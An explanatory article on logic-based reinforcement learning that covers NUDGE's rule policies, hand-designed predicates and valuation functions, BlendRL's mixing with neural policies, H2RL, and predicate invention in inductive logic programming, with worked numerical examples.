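# Hand-Designed Predicates in Logic-Based Reinforcement Learning

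## How a logic policy turns facts into actions

Logic-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns by trial and error and chooses its actions by applying logical rules. In a simple video game, a rule might make the agent go right if it lacks the key and the key is to its right. People can read the rule because it uses named properties and relations ("has the key", "is to the right of"). People usually choose these names and write the code that determines when each property or relation holds.

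Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At every step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and lands in a new state. A *policy* is a function that takes the state and gives each available action a probability. Training searches for a policy with a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards counting a little less. The agent learns only from the rewards that follow its actions and is never told which actions are correct. In most modern work the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why the agent moved left rather than right. A *logic policy* instead computes the action probabilities from weighted rules.

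The rules are written in first-order logic. A *predicate* is a named property or relation that is true or false of objects in a state. For example, has_key takes one object and closeby takes two. A predicate applied to objects is an *atom*. The objects can be particular ones, such as obj1 and obj2, or they can be represented by *variables*, such as O1 and O2, which stand for any object. An atom without variables, such as closeby(obj1, obj2), is a *ground atom*, or fact. A rule has a *head*, the atom it concludes, and a *body*, the atoms that must hold for the conclusion to follow. A rule whose head is an action is an *action rule*.

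Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, built an agent of this kind called NUDGE. One of their test games, Getout, is small enough to follow by hand. The player has to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding a moving enemy, and the actions are left, right, jump and idle. Here is one of the action rules:

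`right(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, key), ¬has_key(O1), on_right(O2, O1).`

The sign ":-" means "if", the commas mean "and", and "¬" means "not". The rule means "go right if O1 is the agent, O2 is a key, O1 does not have the key, and O2 is to the right of O1". Another rule for going right applies later in the game, when the agent has the key and the door is to the right. NUDGE gives the two rules separate action predicates, right(1) and right(2), so that the same move can have more than one reason.

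Because the rules contain variables, they do not depend on the number of objects in a level. Delfosse and colleagues ran agents trained on the original game, without retraining, in a larger level with five enemies. NUDGE scored 3.6, well below its 17.9 on the original game, but a neural agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored −20.9, hardly better than random play at −22.5.

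### Perceive, reason, act

NUDGE's policy π is a composition of three functions. For a state s,

π(s) = act(reason(perceive(s)))

The input to *perceive* is an object-centric state, a list of detected objects with attributes such as type and position, rather than raw pixels. For every fact that the available predicates and objects allow, the agent calls a *valuation function*, which takes the objects' attributes and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For closeby(obj1, obj2), the function classifies the pair by the distance between their positions. Designers usually write such functions by hand. The output is a long list of truth values. Delfosse and colleagues give a short example: 0.8 for type(obj1, agent), 0.6 for type(obj2, enemy), 0.3 for closeby(obj1, obj2) and 0 for jump(agent). jump(agent) is an action atom, and action atoms always start at 0 because the agent has not concluded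 anything yet.

*Reason* then computes how much support each action has. In ordinary logic, forward reasoning starts from facts and applies rules to add new ones. If every atom in a rule's body is true, the rule's head becomes true. Training by gradients needs outputs that change smoothly with the numbers inside the system, which this true-or-false reasoning doesn't provide. *Differentiable forward reasoning* therefore replaces each logical step with smooth arithmetic, using multiplication for "and" and a smoothed maximum for "or".

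Take the rule for jumping:

`jump(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy), closeby(O1, O2).`

With two objects there are two ways to fill in the variables. Let O1 be obj1 and O2 be obj2, and the atoms in the body have the values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, so

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144.

The other way round, with obj2 as the agent and obj1 as the enemy, the product is close to zero provided the detector got the types roughly right. NUDGE merges the two results with a function called soft-or:

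softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ log(exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ))

Here γ is a positive smoothing parameter. The smaller it is, the closer the result is to the plain maximum. The soft-or of 0.144 and 0 is 0.144 with γ = 0.01 and 0.165 with γ = 0.1. With a small γ, the support for jumping in this state is 0.144.

As a side effect, multiplication tends to give longer rules lower scores, because an extra condition can lower the product but never raise it. If every atom has a value of 0.8, a rule with four atoms scores 0.41 and a rule with two scores 0.64, even though the agent is equally confident in every fact.

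The rules also carry weights. A NUDGE policy has a fixed number of slots, and each slot spreads a total weight of 1 over all the candidate rules using a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The paper illustrates one Getout run with ten candidates and five slots. Before training, each slot's weight is spread across the candidates; afterwards, most of it is on a few. Each rule's support is multiplied by its weight in a slot, and another soft-or combines the slots. In the trained Getout agent, the jump rule has a weight of 0.57, which would reduce a support of 0.144 to 0.082. The rule for going right to the key has a weight of 0.29. So if the enemy is close while the key is to the right, and every atom involved is fully true, jumping gets about twice the support. The weights give a rough order of priority, not estimates of how often each rule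 is correct.

*Act* is the shortest stage. It merges the different reasons for each action, such as right(1) and right(2), with a soft-or and passes the resulting scores through a softmax to get probabilities. To see a fact change a decision, leave the rule weights aside, suppose that going right has a score of 0.4 and that left and idle have 0, and vary nothing except closeby(obj1, obj2):

| closeby | Score for jump | Jump / right, plain softmax | Jump / right, sharper softmax |
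|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 22% / 33% | 10% / 71% |
| 0.3 | 0.144 | 25% / 32% | 18% / 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.288 | 28% / 31% | 31% / 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.432 | 31% / 30% | 48% / 41% |

The last column divides the scores by 0.2 before taking the softmax. A plain softmax over numbers between 0 and 1 gives fairly flat probabilities, but in the paper's overview figure, scores of 0.89 for right and 0.32 for jump become 95% and 5%. Dividing by 0.2 gives probabilities close to those. With or without this division, jumping becomes more likely than going right once closeby passes 0.83, with the rules and all the other facts unchanged.

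In the top row, closeby is zero, so the body of the jump rule is false, yet the agent still jumps 10% or 22% of the time. A weighted action rule raises the probability of an action when its conditions hold but does not forbid the action when they fail, so a reader who takes the rule for a strict "only if" will misjudge what the agent does.

Later systems have kept this design. *BlendRL* (2024) adds a neural policy and mixes its action probabilities with those of the logic policy, but the logic policy still evaluates a valuation function for each state predicate and then reasons forward to the action atoms.

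### What training changes

Training NUDGE settles which rules are candidates and how much weight each of them gets. The candidates come by way of a neural network. Delfosse and colleagues first train an ordinary neural policy on the game's reward and then search for rules that agree with it. The search starts from bare rules, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy", and lengthens the body one atom at a time, drawing on the *vocabulary*, the full set of state predicates that the designers allow. It scores each new rule R by comparing a policy that consists of R alone, π_R, with the neural policy, π_θ, over a set of states:

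score(R) = (1/N) Σₛ π_θ(s) · π_R(s)

The dot product is large in states where both policies put their probability on the same actions. The divisor N grows with how often R's body holds, which keeps short, vague rules from scoring well just because they apply almost everywhere. The search keeps the best few rules and lengthens them again in the next round.

This guidance greatly reduces the number of rules. On Loot, a game of keys and chests, a version of the agent that accepted every generated rule had 40 rules, while the most selective version of NUDGE needed 8. The unguided version also earned lower returns than NUDGE and the neural agent on all three logic games.

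The reward then tunes the weights directly. The method is actor-critic learning: the logic policy is the actor, and the critic is a neural network v that estimates how much return to expect from a state. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, the algorithm computes the critic's error,

δ = r + 0.99 v(s′) − v(s),

where 0.99 is the discount on later rewards. If δ is positive, the step went better than the critic had estimated. The rule weights W then change according to

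W ← W + δ ∇_W ln π(a | s),

which makes the action a more likely in that state after a good surprise and less likely after a bad one. Suppose the agent jumps with the enemy close by, survives, and δ comes out positive. The jump rule supported that action, so its weight goes up. Differentiability earns its keep here, because the gradient has to run from the action's probability back through the soft-or and the products to each weight.

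Tuning the weights improves performance. Delfosse and colleagues ran agents with the same rules but every weight fixed at 1. These agents scored 11.6 on Getout, compared with 17.9 for NUDGE. On Loot they scored 0.5, no better than random play, compared with 5.7 for NUDGE.

The published updates change the rule weights and the critic but not *perceive*, so reward during this training doesn't change how near an enemy must be for closeby to count as true.

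### Reading the rules and explaining a decision

Delfosse and colleagues call a policy *interpretable* if people can read it out as rules. These are the rules with high weights after training, and the paper lists five for Getout: one to jump if the enemy is close, two to go left or right towards the key while lacking it, and two to go left or right towards the door once holding it. Someone who has never seen the agent play can check such a list for gaps. The researchers added labels such as "right, to key" by hand for clarity, and the computation works just as well with right(1).

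People can also edit a logic policy, because they can read its rules. In 3Fishes, another of the test games, the agent steers a fish that has to eat a smaller fish and dodge a bigger one. The researchers made a variant in which colour instead of size determines which fish is food, and adapted the trained NUDGE agent by replacing the atom is_bigger with same_color. Without retraining, it scored 3.6, against −0.4 for the neural agent. The comparison favours NUDGE, since a person gave it the new rule and the network had no way of receiving it. The researchers also note that a small red fish is easier to dodge than a big one. Still, the edit took one word, and nobody knows which weights to change in a network to get the same effect. The edit was possible only because a predicate for "same colour" already existed.

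In their usage, a policy is *explainable* if one can identify the inputs that drove a particular action in a particular state. The list of rules cannot show this alone, because it is the same in every state. NUDGE again uses gradients, this time of the action atoms with respect to the input facts, to measure how much the support for an action would change if a fact became slightly more true. In the jump example, closeness matters most. Before any rule weights are applied, the gradient for closeby is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, compared with 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the enemy's type and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the agent's type.

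It ranks highest, though, because it has the lowest truth value of the three facts. The smallest factor in a product always has the largest gradient, so the method picks out the fact whose change would most affect the decision, which may not be the fact that most supported it. When all the facts in a rule are nearly certain, the difference is small.

In the paper's example, the agent goes right, and the large gradients fall on ¬has_key(agent) and on_right(key, agent). These give a sensible explanation, that the agent went right because it had no key and the key was on that side. The researchers applied the same method to the neural agent in the same state. The highest scores went to the key's horizontal position (1.22), the key's horizontal velocity (1.21) and the enemy's vertical velocity (1.10). The agent's own horizontal position, which is needed to tell which side the key is on, was not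 among them. Because this is a single state, it illustrates the two kinds of explanation better than it tests their reliability.

Both properties depend on the facts that *perceive* produces. A gradient can identify closeby(obj1, obj2), but the valuation function determines the distance at which two objects count as close. Researchers can disagree about whether a policy remains interpretable once a network has learned that function from data.

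## What designers supply and what a fixed vocabulary rules out

Valuation functions are only one of the things that somebody has to provide before a logic policy can start to learn. There are four in all:

1. The objects and their attributes, such as position, colour or orientation. Whatever is missing here stays missing, because no code can work out same_color from a list of positions.
2. The predicates, each with its number of arguments and their types. In the Atari game Kangaroo, on_ladder takes the player and a ladder, so the program never has to consider on_ladder(ladder1, ladder1).
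3. The valuation functions for those predicates.
4. The rules, or else templates that fix the shape of a rule (how many atoms its body may have, for instance) and leave training to fill it in.

A system can learn one of these and still depend on people for the rest, as NUDGE does with its rules.

### Who supplies what, from 2001 to 2026

Relational reinforcement learning has depended on hand-designed predicates since Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens introduced it in 2001. In their work, states were given as facts about objects, such as which block stands on which, so nobody had to compute truth values from coordinates. Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL), which Jiang and Luo published in 2019, brought differentiable rule learning into reinforcement learning and generates its rules from templates. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) find the same limitation in NLRL, NUDGE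 and BlendRL, where people specify the predicates and their meanings by hand and usually have to redo much of that work for a new environment.

Some recent papers take the predicates as given. The first formal assumption in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) is that the predicates and the mapping from states to atoms are available before training. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) leaves the predicates to the task designer and assumes that functions for evaluating them exist. Both methods learn rules on small versions of a task and reuse them on larger ones.

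*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses predicates to determine when a robot earns intermediate rewards in training, while the policy itself contains no rules. The policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A language model splits an instruction, such as packing a lunch, into subtasks, and a fixed procedure maps each subtask to a yes-or-no predicate over the simulator's state, such as whether an object is inside a box. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, this raised one network's success rate to 49.1%, compared with 41.5% for the best competing reinforcement-learning method. The vocabulary still excludes some subtasks, such as "approach the box", which earns no reward because it has no reliable yes-or-no test.

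The table names the supplier of each part.

| System | Objects and attributes | Predicates | Valuation functions | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reinforcement learning (2001) | the task | designer | none needed | training |
| NLRL (2019) | the task | designer | designer | training, within templates |
| NUDGE (2023) | detector or game | designer | designer | search guided by a neural policy |
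| *BlendRL* | game memory | language model, from a designer's description | language model | language model, from a designer's sentences |
| Veronese and colleagues | the task | designer | designer | training on small tasks |
| Murari and colleagues | the task | designer | designer | training on small tasks |
| Yin and colleagues | simulator | language model plus fixed procedure | simulator checks | none |

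The language model GPT-4o wrote BlendRL's predicates, code and rules, but the researchers' prompts already contained some of the strategy. For Seaquest, a game in which a submarine collects divers, they told GPT-4o, "Go up to rescue if full divers are collected." GPT-4o only had to put that sentence into logical notation.

*BlendRL* supports this reading with an experiment that replaced the example rules in the prompt with bad ones, including a rule to go right when an enemy gets close. With three bad examples, GPT-4o still produced the intended rules in all ten trials for each of three games. With no examples, it failed every time, often because it got the format wrong. So GPT-4o learned the format from the examples and took the strategy from the English sentences.

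The two papers disagree about who wrote BlendRL's valuation functions. *BlendRL* says a language model wrote the code, while Shindo and colleagues call it hand-crafted. Either way, someone had to finalize the code before training, and it is tailored to particular games.

### Three meanings of "left of"

Valuation functions don't transfer easily even when the word stays the same. Shindo and colleagues show this with "left of" in three Atari games.

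| Game | When the player counts as "left of" the target |
|---|---|
| Kangaroo | the player is to the left of the ladder and on the same platform |
| Seaquest | the player is to the left of the diver, at any depth |
| Skiing | the player is to the left of the midpoint between the next two flags |

Suppose a designer reuses the Seaquest function in Kangaroo. A ladder to the right but two floors up now makes left_of true, and unless another atom checks the floor, the agent walks towards a ladder that it cannot reach. In Skiing, suppose the flags are at horizontal positions 50 and 90 and the skier is at 60. The skier is right of the first flag but left of the midpoint, which is 70. A function that compares the skier with the first flag would give the opposite answer from the one the game needs. People adjust to such differences without noticing them, whereas a program needs three functions.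 (Shindo and colleagues go on to train networks that learn the differences.)

A predicate's code can also differ from what a reader would guess from its name. BlendRL's rule for going right in Kangaroo has two conditions, left_of and same_floor, but the printed code for left_of already checks that the player and ladder are on the same level. The same-level check therefore enters the product twice.

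The printed left_of also passes a true-or-false comparison through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.73. As printed, left_of gives 0.73 when the kangaroo is to the left of a ladder on its own level and 0.5 when it is to the right. The closeness function applies a sigmoid to the distance itself, so its value rises as two objects move apart, the opposite of what its name implies. The listing may differ from the code that ran. But when Shindo and colleagues plotted BlendRL's closeness predicate for enemies in Seaquest, they found that its value was almost uniform across the screen, which the rules alone do not show.

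### States that the policy cannot tell apart

A bad valuation function can be rewritten by a designer who notices it. A missing predicate sets a limit that no amount of training removes. Write φ(s) for the truth values that *perceive* returns in state s. The policy is then

π(s) = act(reason(φ(s))),

and the last two stages receive no other information about the state. So for any two states,

if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then π(s₁) = π(s₂).

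This is true for every set of rules and every choice of weights. The designer has to add a predicate, change a valuation function or give the policy some other input.

Take Getout, the game with the key and the door, and remove has_key from the vocabulary. The agent stands between the key's starting place on its left and the door on its right. In state A it has no key and should go left. In state B it has the key and should go right. Suppose that the two states are equally likely, that all the remaining atoms have the same values in both, and that this one move settles whether the agent succeeds. If the agent goes left with probability p, it does so in both states, and it goes right with probability at most 1 − p. Its expected success is at most

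½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½.

Without has_key, no training can do better than a coin flip. Restoring it raises the limit to 1, because the agent can then go left in A and right in B.

The failure is harder to spot when the states are not equally common, because the agent looks undertrained. If A makes up 70% of cases, the best policy always goes left and succeeds 70% of the time.

Leaving out has_key may not stop the agent from winning the game. If the key vanishes from the list of objects when the agent picks it up, the agent can use the atom type(O2, key) to tell whether it has the key, so the limit depends on the whole vocabulary and not on any single predicate. In a long episode, the agent may also get enough tries that it might wander into the key and later into the door, and so win more slowly.

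*BlendRL* tests what happens when concepts are missing by leaving certain facts out of the instructions for GPT-4o. The instructions don't say that the kangaroo can punch monkeys, that the submarine can shoot, or that the player in Donkey Kong can jump over barrels. The resulting action rules for Kangaroo are about the player and the ladders. A monkey right beside the kangaroo doesn't change the value of any atom in these rules, so the logic policy acts as if the monkey were not there.

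The researchers gave the same rules to NUDGE, which has no neural policy to help it during play. It scored 3,058 in Kangaroo, where enemies are few, slightly above the human score of 2,739. It scored only 64 in Seaquest, well below the 215.5 for random play, and 122 in Donkey Kong, where humans scored 7,320. Missing predicates only partly explain the low scores, since the Seaquest rules also don't include one for firing.

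### The cost of a larger vocabulary

The obvious remedy is to supply every predicate that might be useful. But the number of possible rules grows much faster than the vocabulary. With n candidate atoms, the number of different bodies of one, two or three atoms is

n + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6.

Ten atoms give 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 bodies, and 40 atoms give 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,700, about 61 times as many.

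Forty atoms is also a reasonable number, since one two-place predicate over four variables already gives 12 because the order of the arguments matters. If each atom can also be negated, the totals become 1,160 and 82,240.

Each rule body can be combined with each action, and each resulting rule has to be scored against the neural policy. With Getout's four actions and, say, 1,000 states, the small vocabulary requires 700,000 comparisons and the large one 42.8 million, not counting negations. NUDGE's step-by-step search avoids scoring every rule, but it can discard a good rule early if the first two atoms look useless without the third. A larger pool of candidate rules also makes it more likely that an irrelevant rule will agree with the neural policy by chance.

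Memory use is also a problem, because the number of ground atoms grows quickly with the number of objects. Without type restrictions, a two-place predicate over 20 objects gives 380 ground atoms, excluding pairs of an object with itself. NUDGE stores its reasoning steps in a table whose size grows with the number of filled-in rules times the number of ground atoms, so 1,000 rules and 2,000 atoms require on the order of 2 million entries.

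BlendRL stores the connections as a graph, and its memory use grows with the *sum* of the two numbers, here 3,000. *BlendRL* reports that in Seaquest, the table-based reasoner could run at most 100 copies of the game in parallel on a 40 GB graphics processor, while the graph-based one ran more than 500. The graph reduces the memory needed to reason with a large vocabulary, but it does not reduce the number of candidate rules.

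Before the agent has played, a designer has to guess which distinctions will matter. If there are too few predicates, the policy treats different situations as identical, but adding too many makes the search slow and unreliable.

### BlendRL's answer: add a neural policy

BlendRL accepts that the vocabulary will be incomplete and runs a neural network alongside the rules. The logic policy works on z, the object-centric state. The neural policy works on x, the last few screen images. The agent's action probabilities are a weighted average of the two:

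π(s) = β · π_neural(x) + (1 − β) · π_logic(z)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and changes from state to state. Suppose the network gives punching a probability of 0.8 and climbing 0.1, while the rules give punching 0.05 and climbing 0.7. With β = 0.8, the agent punches with probability 0.65 and climbs with probability 0.22. With β = 0.2, it punches with probability 0.20 and climbs with probability 0.58.

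Either a network or a second set of weighted rules can compute β. In Kangaroo, these *blending rules* give control to the neural policy when a monkey or a coconut is close, and to the logic policy when nothing is around. GPT-4o translated them, like the action rules, from sentences people wrote. Training adjusts the rule weights, the blending weights and the neural policy together.

To stop the agent from relying on one policy alone, the training objective includes a small bonus,

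−β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β),

which is largest when β is 0.5. In Kangaroo and Seaquest, agents with blending rules earned about twice the return of agents that used a network to set β.

The has_key example shows how far mixing can help. Suppose that the blending rules use the same incomplete vocabulary. States A and B then get the same β as well as the same logic policy, so only the network can treat them differently. If the network is always right, expected success is at most

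β + (1 − β) × ½ = (1 + β)/2.

That gives 0.6 for β = 0.2 and 0.9 for β = 0.8, and everything above 0.5 comes from the agent's uninterpretable part.

In its own paper, BlendRL beat NUDGE and a neural agent trained with PPO in all three games. The rules also helped when the game changed. With enemies or barrels removed, BlendRL still completed the tasks, while the neural agent collected no reward because it had learned to fight instead of pursuing the goal.

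In *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) trained the same two kinds of agent again to compare them with their own method, and got different results.

| Game | PPO in *BlendRL* | BlendRL in *BlendRL* | PPO, re-run by Ye and colleagues | BlendRL, re-run by Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 790 | 12,619 | 14,592 | 1,482 |
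| Seaquest | 837 | 4,204 | 3,247 | 117 |
| Donkey Kong | 2,080 | 3,541 | 4,536 | 85 |

The ranking is reversed in every game. Unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation, because the two papers share two authors, Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting. Ye and colleagues ran 128 copies of the game in parallel, while *BlendRL* used 512 and credits much of its success to running many copies. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Shindo and colleagues used 32 copies and report 4,706 for BlendRL in Seaquest. Until somebody finds the cause, BlendRL's advantage over a plain neural agent is uncertain.

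Scores are also a poor guide to what these agents do. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the PPO agents with 14,592 points in Kangaroo never reached the second floor. They stayed in a corner and punched enemies for points. Shindo and colleagues found that BlendRL had the highest return of the agents they compared in Seaquest, but it never achieved the goal of rescuing all six divers. In Kangaroo, where ladders matter more than combat, it reached the goal 3.48 times per episode.

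### What the neural share does to readability

A person can still read BlendRL's action rules, but those rules alone no longer determine what the agent does. One of the rules in Seaquest is to go up when oxygen is low. The blending rules support the logic policy with a weight of 0.02 when oxygen is low, and the network with a weight of 0.98 when an enemy is nearby. When both conditions hold, the network has most of the control and the oxygen rule has little effect. Someone who read only the action rule would expect the submarine to surface in time.

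Because the blending rules are readable, a person can see when the network takes over, though not what it will do next. It takes over close to enemies, where a wrong move does the most harm. In Seaquest, its share also grows during training as the agent survives long enough to meet more enemies, so the rules describe less of the agent's behaviour as it improves.

Explanations of single decisions can also be incomplete. *BlendRL* explains the decision in each state with the facts that most influenced the logic policy and a map of the pixels that most influenced the network. The researchers found that when the network is in control, the logic explanation still looks tidy but may omit the object that matters, such as a monkey next to the kangaroo. The pixel map highlights such objects but is very noisy.

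They also had a language model turn explanations into plain English. Its prompt contained a task description, the logic policy's facts and the action taken, but neither β nor any information about the network. If the network made the agent go right and a ladder happened to be on the right, the text could still present the ladder as the reason.

### Using logic only during training

Another way to handle an incomplete vocabulary is to let the rules guide learning and then fade out. Murari and colleagues multiply the network's probability for each action the rules recommend by 1 + λε, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. λ is the trust placed in the rules, and ε shrinks during training. For example, if the rules recommend one of five equally likely actions, and λ and ε are both 1, that action's probability rises from 20% to 33%. When ε reaches zero, the rules no longer change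 the network's probabilities.

Veronese and colleagues use a similar decay and state that their predicates need not cover everything relevant to the task. The predicates can be incomplete because the network also receives the state separately, so it can output different actions for two situations with identical atoms.

Ye and colleagues take the idea further with a method called H2RL. It relies on *options*, which are small policies for subtasks such as climbing or shooting. A logic policy, the *logic manager*, chooses among options instead of single moves. One of its rules for Seaquest is:

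`deliver_diver(X) :- full_divers(X), oxygen_high(B).`

The researchers first train a neural policy together with the logic manager, mixing their action probabilities much as BlendRL does. The options are already trained and do not change. The researchers then discard the manager and the options and train the neural policy alone on the ordinary game.

After both stages, the agent scored 131,842 in Kangaroo and 216,793 in Donkey Kong, compared with 14,592 and 4,536 for PPO. The Donkey Kong scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 125,655. How far the agents climbed in Kangaroo is more telling than the scores. Three standard neural methods never reached the second floor without H2RL. With its first stage, all three reached that floor every time, and two reached the fourth floor in every run. These results come from agents that had finished only the first stage, so they don't show how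 the final agent earns its much higher score.

The researchers also tested whether the object information alone could explain the gain by giving a PPO agent the object-centric state as well as the pixels. The agent scored 14,247 in Kangaroo and never reached the third floor, which suggests that the gain came from the guidance of the rules and options.

That guidance took a lot of human work. Besides the predicates and rules, domain experts chose the options, the modified games for training them and a reward function for each option. The option for shooting enemies in Seaquest, for example, earned 1 point for a hit and lost 10 for moving up or down, in a version of the game where oxygen never ran out. The first stage brought no clear gain in Seaquest, and Ye and colleagues suggest that their rules or options may be the cause.

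H2RL therefore needs more from its designers than NUDGE does. Its final policy is an ordinary neural network, so nobody can check it for a missing rule or adapt it by swapping one predicate for another, the way Delfosse and colleagues did in the fish game.

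## Inventing predicates by defining them from existing ones

BlendRL and H2RL cope with a missing predicate by giving a neural network some or all of the control. A learner can also add a predicate that the designer did not supply, which is called *predicate invention*. The oldest method comes from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. The learner makes up a new symbol and writes rules that define it using existing predicates.

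Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, illustrate this with family relations. Suppose a learner has to define "grandparent" and knows only "mother" and "father". Without invention it needs four rules, one for each combination:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), father(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).
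grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).
```

With invention, three shorter rules do the same work:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

A person would call inv "parent", but the rules work equally well under any name. Using inv reduces the number of atoms in the grandparent rules from 12 to 7, counting both heads and bodies. For great-grandparents, the number falls from 32 to 8, because the learner would need eight rules without inv.

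The rules for inv derive its truth value from those of mother and father, so the designer doesn't have to write a valuation function for it, as they do for closeby and on_ladder. Any mistake in the code for mother or father therefore carries over to inv.

Under Cropper and Morel's formal definition, a set of learned rules contains an invented predicate if it uses a predicate symbol that appears in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. They call invention *necessary* if the learner cannot write any correct set of rules without it, and *useful* if it allows a better set, which in their paper means one with fewer atoms. Both properties depend on which rules the learner is allowed to write, so a predicate that is necessary for a learner limited to short rules may not even be useful to one that can write long ones.

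### Why the search is hard

Muggleton and Buntine (1988), in *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution*, built an early system of this kind, called CIGOL ("logic" backwards). Resolution is a standard step in logical proof that can combine two rules by replacing an atom in the body of one with the body of the other, which concludes that atom. For example, it combines the short grandparent rule with "inv if mother" to produce a grandparent rule that mentions mother. Inverting resolution reverses this step. The learner starts with two finished rules that differ only in having mother or father in one place, and it proposes a missing predicate that covers both.

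CIGOL then prompted its human teacher to name the new predicate and to answer questions that tested the system's generalisations. It still relied on a person, but to name and check concepts rather than supply them.

More than three decades later, Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, found that most systems in the field still did not support predicate invention. One difficulty is that the learner gets no examples of the predicate it must invent. It is told which pairs are grandparents, for example, but not which pairs satisfy inv. It has to decide when a new predicate is worth adding, and choose the number, order and types of its arguments.

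These choices multiply. Suppose the learner has ten two-place predicates and may define new ones only by chaining two of them:

`P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).`

Chaining two predicates from a vocabulary of 10 allows 100 definitions. If all of them join the vocabulary, there are 110 predicates to chain and 12,100 possible definitions at the next level. Every invented predicate also adds candidate atoms for the action rules, so invention can bring back the large rule search that comes with a large vocabulary.

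Systems have mostly kept the search manageable by asking people for more guidance. Some have the user declare *placeholders*, which specify the number and types of arguments each invented predicate takes. Cropper and colleagues remark that this "rather defeats the point". Others use *metarules*, which are templates with blanks for the predicates, such as the chaining rule above. A user can reuse metarules across tasks, but a learner with the wrong ones may find no solution.

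Cropper and Morel's own system, POPPI, needs neither. It generates a set of rules, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to rule out related sets. The user only has to set limits on the number of rules, atoms and variables. In one experiment, a robot on a 100 × 100 grid had to learn to move right k times, given a single predicate for moving right once. For k = 16, a learner without invention needs one rule with 17 atoms. POPPI can invent "move right four times" and use it four times, which takes 10 atoms. POPPI learned these plans far faster than POPPER, the version without invention.

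The robot task favours invention by design. On list-processing puzzles where invention should not help, POPPI usually took longer, for example 91 seconds instead of 48 to learn to find a duplicate. It also wastes time testing equivalent definitions. If an invented predicate means "move right twice", POPPI still tries "right, invented predicate, right" after rejecting "invented predicate, right, right".

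### Invented predicates in a blocks-world agent

The learner in these experiments gets examples of right and wrong answers, but Jiang and Luo (2019) showed in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* that a reinforcement-learning agent can also invent predicates when it gets only rewards. They tested their system, NLRL, in a blocks world with four blocks and a floor, where the agent can move only the top block of a column. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.02 for each step before that, with a limit of 50 steps.

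The three tasks are UNSTACK, where the agent must spread a column of blocks out on the floor; STACK, where it must pile scattered blocks into one column; and ON, where it must put one particular block on another. Jiang and Luo supplied on(X,Y), top(X) and isFloor(X), plus goalOn(X,Y) for the ON task. They also wrote by hand the code that turns a state into these facts.

NLRL needs a hand-written `top` predicate because its rules cannot contain "not". A block is on top if no other block is on it. In a language without negation, adding a fact can add conclusions but never remove one. Putting block e on block d adds the fact `on(e, d)` but makes `top(d)` false, so `top` cannot be defined from `on` alone in such a language. NUDGE's rules do allow negated atoms. The predicates a learner can invent therefore depend on its rule language as well as its vocabulary.

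For UNSTACK, the agent invented one predicate that marks blocks at height two or more and another that marks the blocks to move. With readable names, such a policy can be written in three rules:

```
high(X) :- on(X,Y), on(Y,Z).
movable(X) :- high(X), top(X).
move(X,Y) :- movable(X), isFloor(Y).
```

The definition of high works because the floor is not on anything, so if X is on Y and Y is on something, Y must be a block. In a single column with a at the bottom and d on top, b, c and d are high, but only d is also on top, so d moves to the floor. It is no longer high there, and c moves next.

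The policy for STACK is more typical of what learned definitions look like. Jiang and Luo print it as five weighted rules, each with two conditions. In words, they are:

| Head of the rule | Conditions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| pred1(X,Y) | X is on something, and Y is the top of a column | 0.964 |
| pred2(X) | X is on something, and that something is the floor | 0.970 |
| pred3(X) | X is on some Y, and pred1(Y,X) is true | 0.960 |
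| pred4(X,Y) | pred2(X) is true, and so is pred1(Y,X) | 0.923 |
| move(X,Y) | pred3(Y) is true, and so is pred4(X,Y) | 0.903 |

Some of these predicates are easy to name. pred2 is true of blocks directly on the floor, and pred3 of the top block in a column of at least two. pred1(X,Y) is true when X is a block and Y is the top of a column, which Jiang and Luo admit has no meaningful interpretation. pred4 marks a block that stands alone on the floor, but it also takes a second argument, which can be any block. Under the combined rules, the agent moves a lone block from the floor onto a column of two or more.

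In the state where a, b and c form a column and d stands alone, pred3 is true only of c and pred4 only of d, so the policy is to move d onto c. If every block is alone on the floor, as at the start of training for STACK, no column has two blocks, so the rules give no action and the agent moves at random.

The weights add more randomness. Every rule has a weight above 0.9, but if the weights multiply through the definitions, the support for moving d onto c is only about 0.72. NLRL spreads the remaining 0.28 evenly over all 25 possible moves.

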